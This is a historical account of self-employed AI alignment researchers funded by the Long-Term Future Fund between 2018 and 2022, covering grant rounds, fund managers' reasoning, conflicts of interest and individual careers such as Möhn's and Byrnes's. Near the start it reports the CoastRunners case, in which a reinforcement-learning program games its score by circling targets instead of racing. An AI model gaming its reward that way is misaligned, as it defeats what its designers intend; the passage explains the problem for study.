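# Grant-funded independent AI alignment researchers, 2018–2022

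## What it meant to be an independent alignment researcher

Between 2018 and 2022, a number of people worked full time on AI alignment as independent researchers. They were self-employed and lived on grants or savings, with no employer, university or laboratory supervising their work. The grants were short and came mainly from the donor-supported Long-Term Future Fund. They published mainly on the Alignment Forum website.

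AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn it a numerical reward. Clark and Amodei wanted the program to finish the race, and they assumed that a high score would mean good racing. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. The program worked as trained, but the reward was only close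 to what its designers wanted. Alignment researchers worry about the same mistake in systems that control more important things.

"Alignment" still has no single definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that nobody can yet say what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most current work aims only at making an AI behave as intended. Several of the independent researchers studied the goals themselves and wrote theory about systems that nobody had built.

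### Who paid, and where the work appeared

Most of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that formed around 2010 among people who wanted to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their incomes and careers. Some members, known as longtermists, give great weight to the distant future, and many of them came to see advanced AI as a threat to it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 and was part of EA Funds, which collects and distributes donations. A small group of fund managers assessed and voted on applications. In their closing notice, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the managers recalled that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started. They had deliberately relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. The fund specialised in small grants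 to individuals.

LessWrong is a public discussion site, founded in 2009, where people argue about reasoning, science and AI. Its developers also built the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical posts with restricted membership. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) marked the launch on 29 October 2018 and listed easier entry for newcomers as a core goal. Within about three years, several hundred researchers had contributed some two thousand posts, according to the site's *Welcome & FAQ!*. The field was small enough that Oliver Habryka, the lead developer of LessWrong, was by early 2019 also a fund manager at the LTFF, where he helped decide which independent researchers received grants.

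### Two meanings of "independent"

John Wentworth quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. His 2021 guide for people who might want to do the same, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, explains that independent researchers are self-employed, so they have to work out what is worth doing and how to be useful to anyone. In practice, they usually also have to draw up their own research agenda because there is none to follow.

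A researcher can be self-employed without being self-directed. Wentworth mentions people who are technically self-employed but have an established researcher as a mentor or work with an alignment organisation, and he does not regard them as independent in the fuller sense. So it helps to use "self-employed" for people with no employer and "self-directed" for people who choose their own questions.

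Some cases do not fit neatly into that division. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), in which the LTFF's managers gave their reasons for 21 grants worth $875,150, contains several. Alex Turner was in the third year of a computer science PhD and supported himself by teaching. He asked for one or more terms of funding so that he could spend more time on alignment, and received $30,000. He was working on his own idea, a way of limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. He largely directed his own research, but he falls outside the definition because he was writing a thesis at a university. Like the grants to independent researchers, his paid for hours that he would have spent on something else.

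Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 in the same round for their own theoretical projects. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, were to assess the quality of their work. Assessing work is different from supervising it, so all three count as independent. If someone at MIRI had met them every week and assigned them problems, they would still have been self-employed, but their research would hardly have been independent.

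Whether someone was independent sometimes depended on who received the grant. John Salvatier, who studied how experts pass on their skills, wanted funds to hire Connor Flexman as a collaborator. Habryka instead recommended a $20,000 grant to Flexman directly, so that he could switch to other projects if the collaboration turned out badly. Flexman thus became an independent researcher rather than an employee, though not in alignment. Orpheus Lummis got $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. This was an upskilling grant, which pays someone to learn the field rather than deliver research, so it is debatable whether its recipients are researchers yet.

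An employee who writes about alignment in the evenings chooses his own questions but lives on wages, the reverse of the closely mentored grantee. One commenter on Wentworth's guide took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children. He posted his ideas and kept his job until he had secured a grant to replace his wages. He directed his own work from the start, but he became an independent researcher only when the grant began. Another commenter had just given notice at work, with no grant but about three years of money to live on. If he went on to do the research, he would count as independent as soon as he started.

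### What an institution supplies

A university or employer normally provides a salary, equipment, a supervisor, colleagues, review of finished work, and a name that outsiders trust, and it handles a lot of paperwork. A grant replaces the salary and can cover equipment, but independent researchers are responsible for most of the rest.

Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in the year he wrote his guide, which is a decent living, but grants run out and researchers have to apply for new ones. The LTFF also used grants to support people between jobs. Tegan McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future course of AI, and Habryka wanted her to have time to do solo research and try out other organisations. He argued that without such support, people who leave a job have to chase short-term income when they should be rethinking their plans.

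Independent researchers had no equivalent of a doctoral supervisor. Richard Möhn, who worked on alignment from Kagoshima in Japan, wrote *Job description for an independent AI alignment researcher* to clarify his own role. Under "Reports To" he put "nobody", adding in brackets that in a sense he answered to funders, mentors and people who gave him feedback. In the copy on his own site, he made himself responsible for finding research questions, judging their significance and devising ways to answer them, all of which beginning doctoral students get help with.

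The LTFF did not try to fill the gap. Its managers told the grantees of early 2019 that they only had to spend the money legally and, "in some fashion", on the project they had applied for. Established researchers had little time to spare either. When the organisers of AI Safety Camp applied to the LTFF for $25,000, they gave this as one reason why newcomers found the first steps so hard. Their camp was an early, short cohort programme, with several weeks of joint work online followed by nine days in person. Cohort programmes take in a group of newcomers for a fixed term and give them mentors, peers and usually a stipend.

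Independent researchers could find informal colleagues and reviewers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where questions often got answers but no reader had a duty to respond. One commenter on Wentworth's guide thought this was a poor substitute. He wrote that people who work alone take longer to produce good research, because intuitions develop slowly and supervision makes everything easier. He suggested finding a good supervisor outside AI safety who would tolerate the topic. This would mean giving up some independence for supervision, which he thought was the most important thing an institution provided.

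A funder can take a post at a known university as a sign that somebody has already checked the person who holds it. Without the post, the funder has to do the checking, which people in the field call vetting. The applicant has to make the plan and the skill behind it easy for an outsider to judge, a quality known as legibility. Unfinished theory by an unknown author is hard to judge. The LTFF could tolerate some mistakes because, as Wentworth explained in a comment, it gave money on a hits-based model, funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few successes would make up for the failures.

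Independent research also brought administrative problems. A researcher in France, commenting under the same guide, had a nonprofit administer his grant and handle the taxes. He explained that being self-employed in France makes it harder to rent a flat, get a loan or pay into unemployment insurance, and that a work contract solves much of that. A Canadian alignment researcher had trouble with visas. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained that the visas open to him as a Canadian required a "job", and he wondered whether a university might sponsor him while his grants continued to fund him.

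### The jobs open in 2018

In 2018, alignment researchers who wanted a supervisor and a contract had few places to apply. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* lists seven research fellows at MIRI, then the largest group, at the end of 2016, and probably three to four full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind in London. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5 people.

The best dated estimate for 2018 comes from replies to a LessWrong question, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*. One commenter had counted 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety in September 2018, most with at least a PhD-level background, and another 38 who worked on safety part of the time. Adding MIRI's researchers, even if their number had doubled since 2016, brings the total working mainly on safety to about fifty. Another commenter estimated that about 10,000 researchers,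 give or take a factor of ten, were pushing AI forward in general.

The count of safety researchers comes from one person's spreadsheet, and some laboratories did not make it easy to see who worked on what. A respondent from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, put his group at the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers in 2018, and found even that hard to estimate because students and interns came and went during the year. He doubted that he could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without help. Still, no plausible correction would raise the count from fifty to several hundred.

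With so few researchers in the field, there were few vacancies, and a lack of money was not always the reason there weren't more. The LTFF's managers understood that Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put alignment ideas into practice, was limited more by hiring than by funding, and they judged MIRI's finances solid. An organisation of ten people can train only a limited number of beginners at once, however much money it has.

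Location also limited people's options. The main employers were in and around San Francisco, London and Oxford. The hobbyist with the full-time job could not join an organisation because he did not want to move to another city, and Möhn wrote in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. For people like them, a grant was almost the only way to do the work full time.

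### Why time was nearly enough

Much alignment research at that point did not need a laboratory, so it made sense to work on it independently. A large part of it was conceptual, dealing with definitions, arguments and theory rather than experiments on trained models. Wentworth studied agency, roughly the question of what it takes for something to have goals and act on them. He described the field as lacking even the right frames for its problems. The usual word for this is "preparadigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose workers do not yet share basic questions, methods or standards of success. Wentworth concluded that such a field especially needs people with no commitment to an existing agenda.

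This kind of theorist needs no computing cluster, data or staff. Wentworth told anyone drawn to the work to sit down with a notebook, think about how they would approach it, write up any promising ideas on LessWrong, and apply for a grant. His own applications took about a day each.

Independent research took some preparation as well as time. Wentworth's advice was for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate-level knowledge, with or without the degree. His own work drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He also told newcomers to read a good deal of earlier alignment work, partly to avoid repeating what had already failed. He guessed that someone who knew as much as he had in 2018, and was sure they wanted to enter the field, would need a few months of groundwork before a first application.

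## 2018–2019: the first grants to individuals

At the start of 2018, someone who had done this groundwork had no obvious place to apply for funding. The LTFF had been making grants since March 2017, but to organisations. People who wanted to work on alignment independently relied on a handful of other sources, most of them new and small.

### Who paid before the fund did

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, funded some individuals with his own money. In 2018 he invited people who wanted to do alignment work to apply to him, and he funded Richard Möhn, the researcher in Kagoshima, for a year. Christiano also ran the AI Alignment Prize with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two LessWrong contributors. The prize paid for finished work instead of time, so it could supplement a wage but nobody could rely on it for a year's income. Its first round took entries from 3 November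 to 31 December 2017. The organisers had planned to give away $5,000 but divided $15,000 among six winners.

In 2018 Greg Colbourn set up the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England. Guests working on projects connected with effective altruism could have free lodging and meals for up to two years, so modest savings could last them a long time.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) began by giving researchers who study threats to humanity's survival administrative help, expert consultations and technical support without going through a university. Its founder, Andrew Critch, asked the LTFF for $50,000. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) write-up records a grant of $14,838, which was all the money the fund had at the time. BERI later paid individuals too, including a man named only as Jacob L. in the records of EA Funds, who was building a forecasting platform for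 AI researchers. BERI covered his project expenses, and he received a half-time salary from EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran EA Funds. He then dropped out of a master's degree to work on the platform full time, ran into logistical trouble with his other funders, and asked the LTFF for $27,000 for food, lodging and travel.

### The fund changes hands

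Nick Beckstead ran the LTFF alone from its start until the summer of 2018. During that time he also ran a second fund for the effective altruism community, and his main job was at Open Philanthropy, a far larger grantmaker. In July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer complained in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) that neither fund had made a grant since January, and that the improvements CEA had promised by July had not appeared.

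Beckstead was about to make his last grants. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) write-up, which covers both of his funds, lists four grants from the LTFF:

- $488,994 to MIRI
- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning
- $162,537 to CEA itself
- $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation

The grants total about $917,000, and none went to an individual researcher. The fund's largest grant went to MIRI, which was already attracting big donors. MIRI (2018) announced the grant in the same update as a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

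CEA (2018) published Beckstead's reasons for leaving that August. He had agreed to manage the funds on the understanding that it would take little extra work and that he would pay for things he liked but could not fund through Open Philanthropy. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in these areas grew so quickly. He thought his time was better spent on his main job than on looking for smaller opportunities, especially as EA Grants and BERI had more time for that. He wanted successors who could not make most of their grants by other means. CEA admitted that it had neglected the platform earlier that year. A commenter on the announcement calculated that 22 per cent of all donations to the funds had gone to CEA's affiliates, and observed that a British charity would rarely let one person hand out such large sums.

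On 27 October 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a committee and kept him on as an adviser. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who divided his time between MIRI and Melbourne, as chair. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. CEA expected a team to spend more hours finding and checking applicants and to publish fuller explanations. It also expected five people's personal networks to reach further into the community than one person's. Using personal networks was a sensible way to find unknown researchers, but it made managers likely to judge their own friends. The committee planned three rounds a year. Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and, according to CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, Wage took over as chair. Habryka did most of the fund's public explaining, though he never chaired it in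 these years.

### Four rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund's new team rushed its first round. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) explains that the managers kept the application process very short so they could finish before the end-of-year donation season. They received over 50 applications from smaller projects and ran out of time to assess many of the promising ones. They made five grants totaling $95,500, out of roughly $120,000 available. MIRI got $40,000 and Ought $10,000, and the rest went to a summer school, an informal conference and an online forecasting community. None of the grants paid an individual to do alignment research.

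The managers learned that there was demand. They would have liked to give about $250,000 to smaller projects, and they guessed that funding similar applications every three months would cost around $800,000 a year. They imagined a budget of $2 million a year, with 60 per cent going to established organisations.

The managers opened applications for the next round for about a month in early 2019, then reopened them for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They voted independently and discussed the applications until they agreed on the recipients. The fund then paid $875,150 to 21 recipients. MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000 between them, or 29 per cent, less than half the share that the managers had foreseen for established organisations. Most of the rest went to individuals and very small projects.

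The table counts grants to named people who wanted to do, or learn to do, AI alignment research. It includes grants to university students but not grants for AI forecasting, strategy or policy.

| Round | Total paid | All grants | Individual alignment grants | Range | Sum of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $95,500 | 5 | 0 | none | $0 |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | 5 | $10,000–$30,000 | $130,000 |
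| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | 4 | $10,000–$30,000 | $83,000 |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 | 4 | $10,000–$43,000 | $113,000 |

The five in April were Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan, David Girardo and Orpheus Lummis. The four in August were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Alexander Siegenfeld, Stag Lynn and Joar Skalse, and the four in November were John Wentworth, Daniel Demski, Vojtěch Kovařík and Joe Collman. Whom to count is partly a matter of judgement. Tegan McCaslin, for example, is left out because she worked on forecasting, though she worked alone on grants of $30,000 and then $40,000. A strict count of independent researchers would also exclude Turner, Siegenfeld and Skalse, who were students, leaving ten.

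These thirteen grants came to $326,000, about 18 per cent of what the fund paid out over the four rounds. Seven of them were for exactly $30,000, but the time they were meant to cover varied widely. Gietelink Oldenziel's was supposed to last about a year and a half. Kovařík, a mathematician who had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, received $43,000 to spend a year visiting research groups.

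Habryka (2019) gives two totals for the November 2019 grants, $466,000 at the top of the page and $471,000 below the list. The listed grants add up to $466,000. The forum version at first had $3,000 more for a novelist, and it has $2,000 more for a conference, which accounts for the $5,000 difference.

### What the managers wrote

The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation. In April 2019 Habryka wrote 13 of the 21 explanations. He thought funders in effective altruism told applicants too little, so he tried to give his real reasons and biggest hesitations, even where he could have offered a more defensible argument.

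His account of Turner's $30,000 grant is the best example. Turner was building towards a thesis on mild optimisation, meaning systems that do not push a goal to extremes, and corrigibility, meaning systems that let people correct them. The previous summer he had worked on impact measures, a way of limiting an AI system's side effects. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Turner asked what rule would make such a machine stop after a few thousand. His answer, Attainable Utility Preservation, starts with a set of other goals the machine might have had. Before each action, the machine compares how well it could pursue those goals after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The bigger the difference, the bigger the penalty. Taking over a factory would greatly change what else the machine could achieve,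 so the penalty would be large.

Habryka liked Turner's approach. Turner had worked through mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, asked publicly what to study next, and started on open problems long before he had covered the recommended background. He was soon making new contributions and working with DeepMind's safety team. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core of the alignment problem, and other researchers had told him the same. He recommended the grant because people whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's idea. Without their support, he wrote, he would probably have refused or offered less, and would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not his research direction.

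Zhu wrote the explanations for Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, and they are much shorter. Srinivasan planned to define precisely what a given AI system can and cannot represent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can consider patterns on a board and sequences of future moves. It cannot represent a plan to seize power, so in one sense it is safe however well it plays. Researchers judge such things by intuition, and Srinivasan wanted them to be able to prove them from a system's architecture and training. Zhu explained the grant by saying that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety every time he and Srinivasan talked. He gave the same two reasons, in almost the same words, for Kunapuli and Girardo.

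Zhu, who wrote the case for six of the first nine individual alignment grants, recorded no doubts about Girardo, Kunapuli or Srinivasan. In support of Girardo, who was applying abstract mathematics to how minds build hierarchies of concepts, he cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI. He cited no outside opinion on Kunapuli or Srinivasan, whose work MIRI assessed only after the grants had been paid. Readers who did not know Zhu had almost no basis for judging these grants.

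The August explanations rely more on outside opinions. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes Gietelink Oldenziel's plan to use category theory and related branches of mathematics to study self-reference, the difficulties that arise when a system reasons about itself. MIRI had already offered him an internship. Afterwards he would report regularly to MIRI's researchers and get their feedback, which was closer to supervision than anything the April grantees were promised. Zhu, who had talked to him at some length, praised his taste in research problems and again recorded no reservations.

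Skalse asked for $10,000 to study machine learning between terms at Oxford. The money would pay for computing time and let him stay in the city, near other researchers. His main credential was a paper he had co-written on mesa-optimisers, systems that come out of training with a goal of their own, which may differ from the goal they were trained on. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous year. He didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but had the impression that all of the main authors had put in a lot of effort.

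By November 2019 the managers were short of time, and Habryka's explanations shrank to a few lines each. Wentworth received $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction, which would explain how a simple description can leave out most of a system's details and still predict what matters. He planned to test his ideas on real systems to find out quickly when they were wrong. He wanted to apply the theory to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Habryka's two-sentence explanation gave two reasons for the grant. Wentworth had proposed directions at a MIRI summer programme that excited the researchers there, and several alignment researchers had strongly recommended him. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where leading researchers engaged with them in detail. Anyone could read those exchanges, so in that respect the evidence for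 him was better than for any of Zhu's grantees.

The other November grants were based mostly on references. Demski had attended three summer programmes and wanted to finish a paper on the foundations of decision theory that had grown out of one of them. Collman planned a solo project on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. David Krueger, an academic alignment researcher, would guide him, and Habryka wrote that his confidence came largely from Krueger's record of working with people he trusted.

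### The argument over the April 2019 round

Habryka posted the April recommendations on the Effective Altruism Forum before CEA had finished its checks. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150. Commenters objected that the managers were backing unproven people, that some recipients had personal ties to the managers, and that some projects were odd. Habryka had included his hesitations in the explanations, where readers could find support for all of these objections.

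The most unusual project on the list involved no research. Mikhail Yagudin requested $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to participants in two mathematical olympiads. Habryka defended the project at length. He believed that the book taught scientific thinking unusually well, and that olympiad competitors were very able and still young enough to change direction. He also wrote that a substantial number of the community's best people had come to it through the book, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. He conceded that the team was the weakest part of the case, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

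The argument is coherent, but much of the evidence comes from people who already liked the book, including the grantmakers. Habryka could not say how many readers it had failed to interest.

A private donor paid for the books before CEA had reached a decision. CEA did turn down a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout, overruling the fund's managers. The first version of the grant did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA judged a revised version to be outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded her project as well.

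The objection about personal ties was harder to answer. Habryka lived in the same group house as Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research. Habryka disclosed this at the top of his explanation, and added that he was the grant's main advocate and had seen no outside evidence that clearly demonstrated Flexman's competence. He went ahead because he thought Flexman had the makings of a strong researcher, Flexman's collaborator John Salvatier had strongly recommended him, and the grant was very unlikely to do serious harm. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a company he founded with Zhu. Zhu cited this in Srinivasan's favour when summarising his career, and did not call it a conflict of interest. Habryka also recommended $150,000 for CFAR in the same round, and disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee because it gave LessWrong operational support.

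Zhu handled potential conflicts of interest better in the August explanations, where he labelled them as such. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to spend a year improving his technical skills, had been living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him when the fund made the grant. Zhu therefore added an independent assessment from Habryka, who pointed to Lynn's results in mathematical olympiads and his work on summer schools. Siegenfeld was a friend of Zhu's from their student days at MIT, and Zhu cited Benson-Tilsen's support for him. But Zhu still wrote the case for both grants. The field was so small that a rule against funding acquaintances would have excluded many of the applicants the managers were best able to judge. Requiring someone other than the acquaintance to make the case would have excluded far fewer of them.

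Habryka largely agreed that the grantees were unproven but disputed whether this mattered. Of the April grants, he felt least sure about Lummis's $10,000. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the positive reviews he had heard, but he accepted less checking because the grant was the smallest in the round and seemed unlikely to do significant harm. He also admitted that his brief look at McCaslin's research was not the reason for her first grant, and said he would read much more of it if she applied again for solo research. She did, and by November he had seen drafts of her work and heard good reports from researchers he trusted, so at least in her case, a small first grant worked as a trial.

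In August he wrote more generally that he could choose only among the people who applied, and that he had criticisms of almost every project he recommended. He often funded a project because it was one of the few attempts at a kind of work he thought important, as long as it met a moderate standard of quality. He still thought these grants were a much better use of money than the usual alternatives, such as giving to the largest organisations in the field. He estimated that the August round was about 25 per cent less cost-effective than the April one.

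In the comments under Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the forum version of the November write-up, one reader noted that the fund was making very few large or repeated grants and asked who was supposed to support small and medium-sized organisations. A fund manager replied that small projects were the most short of money, because Open Philanthropy and other large funders concentrated on bigger grants to organisations. He saw the LTFF as the first stage, supporting a project until it had achieved enough for the larger funders to evaluate it easily. The reader was not persuaded, and said he knew about seven organisations with 3 to 40 staff, around half of which were frustrated with the funding they could get.

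## 2020: working alone, far from colleagues and mentors

On 12 March 2020 Richard Möhn announced that he was giving up alignment research after four years of trying to make it his profession, part of that time with funding from Paul Christiano. His announcement, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, became his most popular article on LessWrong. He called the attempt "ultimately unsuccessful" and blamed only himself. He wrote that people had treated him well, and he urged others in the field to stay.

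### How Möhn's funding ran out

Möhn drew a diagram of what an independent researcher needs and how the needs are connected. It starts with funding, which buys time for study, research and travel. Study and research lead to results, and travel leads to relationships with other researchers. Results and relationships then bring in more funding, so a shortfall in any of these soon reduces the rest.

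Christiano's support paid for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, with interruptions. Möhn had budgeted $5,000 a month, which he said sounds like a lot to a student but not much compared with what programmers earn. He had to pay his own social insurance, take time off to do his accounts and taxes, and save for periods without a grant. At that rate, the $30,000 that the LTFF most often gave to individuals in alignment in 2019 would have lasted him six months.

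By his own account, Möhn did not use the time well enough. He thought he was good at choosing what to do but slow at doing it. He spent many hours studying Japanese and playing sports, and others dawdling. He noticed the dawdling at the end of 2019 and had it under control early in 2020, by which time the money had run out. An employer would probably have kept paying him while he fixed this, but the time he lost came out of the nine months in which he had to earn his next grant.

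His formal education had ended in 2014 with a bachelor's degree in computer science. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about building software, writing and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. He used some of Christiano's money for months of self-study, including learning the basics of machine learning for the third time. The study wasn't enough, and when he left he worried that he would forget the basics again.

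Möhn's research followed Christiano's ideas. He first wrote a program based on HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with help from copies of himself, who can call on further copies. From June 2019 he read series of posts on the Alignment Forum, listed 23 possible projects and picked one on iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, proposed by Christiano, a person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI system. Developers train a new system to give the same answers without the person, then repeat the cycle with the new system. Möhn wanted to know what happens when the person overseeing the training makes mistakes. He wrote analyses, adapted existing code and ran experiments, but the results "weren't obviously good enough" to persuade Christiano to keep paying.

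Building relationships was harder still, because he lived in Kagoshima, in the far south of Japan, and never met alignment researchers by chance. For family reasons, he did not want to move. He missed the best conferences and summer schools, and felt the others would take too much time and money. To avoid missing more events, he began keeping a public calendar of them. AI Safety Camp then accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of its teams. The camp would have given him collaborators who might have helped him get a grant, but without a grant he could not cover his living expenses while it ran from March to May.

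After Christiano's funding ended, Möhn applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. The EA Foundation Fund later passed to the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose fund managers fund work on s-risks, which are possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Möhn's project was not obviously about that, so the LTFF was probably his better chance. He gives no reasons from either fund, but attributes the rejections to not having built good enough relationships with people who could have convinced the managers of his potential. This fits the LTFF's explanations from November 2019, which relied heavily on references. But he also had doubts about his results, so a good reference might not have been enough.

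### What Möhn would have done differently

Möhn kept revising his account. On 26 March 2020 he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been trying from the beginning to produce results and get hired. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning, he would have produced results much faster in 2019 and convinced Christiano or the LTFF to continue.

According to the timeline at the end of the article, he was a research student at Kagoshima University in 2016, where he studied how interruptions affect reinforcement learning programs. In 2017 he took a part-time job and started implementing a planning algorithm, hoping that BERI would hire him. Ought did not hire him when he applied in 2018, but he improved one of its programs anyway. He chose most of these projects with a possible employer in mind, and had to learn a new area for nearly every one.

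In December 2020 he partly changed his mind. He wrote that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area and built on his earlier work. He also wondered whether he should have chosen type systems and programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment. In May 2021 he added that he would have kept building relationships with researchers in that area.

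The first piece of advice conflicts with the later ones. According to the first, he should have studied for two years before doing any projects, while the later ones would have let him start projects immediately in a narrower field. He had no way to test either approach, and without a supervisor he worked them out only after his funding ended.

He could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps and tried again, but he wanted to do what he enjoyed, which was software development and perhaps management. From October 2020 he coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp. The LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now has a notice for Ashgro, a charity that handles accounting, grants and personnel for AI safety projects. So he seems to have returned to the field to do for others some of the administrative work that had taken up his own time.

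### Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, a professional physicist in Boston, also lived far from the main alignment groups, and the LTFF rejected him too. He kept his full-time job and worked on alignment as a hobby until he got a grant.

He first prepared a short talk introducing the field to newcomers, because he found it easier to study a subject when he had a use for it. He gave the talk to one audience and failed to give it to a second. Then he blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and spent about a year blogging about different ones in his free time. Around June 2020 he began looking for funding to work full time.

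The Long-Term Future Fund rejected his application but gave him precise advice on what he would need if he wanted to reapply. He found the advice hard to follow alongside a job and was making slow progress when another offer arrived. His rejected application had reached other funders. In a public question session that December, the fund's managers explained that they sometimes forwarded applications if the applicant agreed.

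The offer was for a year of full-time work. Byrnes thanked Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, and the donor lottery run by CEA, in which people pool their donations and a randomly drawn donor chooses where the money goes. One reader of his announcement replied that he, the reader, had occasionally been plotting how to help people do this, Byrnes in particular. Byrnes's posts had evidently made him known to people who wanted him to be funded. Much of Möhn's work was code, which probably found fewer readers. Byrnes later wrote on Manifund, a fundraising site for projects, that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

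Möhn and Byrnes differed in too many ways for their cases to show that Möhn should have kept his job and blogged. Byrnes was already a professional scientist, while Möhn had a bachelor's degree. Byrnes also applied some months later, lived in a city full of universities, and received money that depended on a random draw. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up without writing about it, some of whom may have kept their jobs and blogged for years.

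The two cases show that neither distance nor a rejection from the LTFF ruled out a career in alignment. They also suggest that a steady wage made a rejection easier to manage. Byrnes still had an income after his rejection, so he could wait for months and keep writing in the evenings. Möhn had given up his part-time job when Christiano's funding began, so a rejection meant he had to find paid work straight away.

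### Isolation and missing mentorship

Möhn describes isolation and the lack of a mentor, two problems that are easy to confuse. He had no colleagues nearby, no chance meetings and little to keep up his morale. He also had nobody experienced to help him choose a problem, tell him when to abandon one, or teach him how to do research.

Möhn was isolated largely because he lived in Kagoshima. His morale suffered too. He could tell whether the software he wrote worked, but research always left him "full of doubt" about whether he was doing anything useful. He thought more feedback would have helped, but he needed time and relationships to get it.

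His jumping between areas had less to do with where he lived. A beginner working alone in Berkeley, with plenty of friends in the field, could have made the same mistake. Friends can make someone feel better about a badly chosen project, but they may not know it is badly chosen.

People could have either problem without the other. Researchers at universities, for example, did not necessarily have colleagues who cared about alignment. One computer security researcher in academia, who wanted to discuss how to contain an AI system, told LessWrong readers about feeling a little lonely and a little lost.

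Adam Shimi was self-employed but worked with a senior researcher. He had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had been working with Evan Hubinger of MIRI since the middle of that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) write-up records a grant of $60,000 to him for a year of independent research, or $5,000 a month, the same budget Möhn had settled on. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion on the grant.

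Adam Gleave, the fund manager who wrote the explanation of Shimi's grant, said in the December 2020 question session that he tended to think it was hard for people to do great work independently. Before funding anyone to work alone for the long term, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He saw great advantages in the structure and mentorship that organisations provide, and regarded grants mainly as a bridge for people likely to meet the hiring standard within a few years.

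A commenter objected that there weren't enough jobs, so failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Asya Bergal, another fund manager, agreed and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed about the shortage. He had seen extremely talented people miss out on PhD places they would have got a few years earlier. But he would rather help organisations grow faster than have a large share of the field work alone for years.

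The commenter then argued that working alone had already proved effective, since the people who started the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in the subject and less support than newcomers had in 2020. This is a good argument that a mentor is not indispensable, but it is weak evidence about a typical beginner because it leaves out everyone who tried the same way and gave up. Gleave said he would become more enthusiastic if he saw flourishing communities of independent researchers. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but that working alone was still much worse than having a job at an organisation, especially for people who might want a conventional career later.

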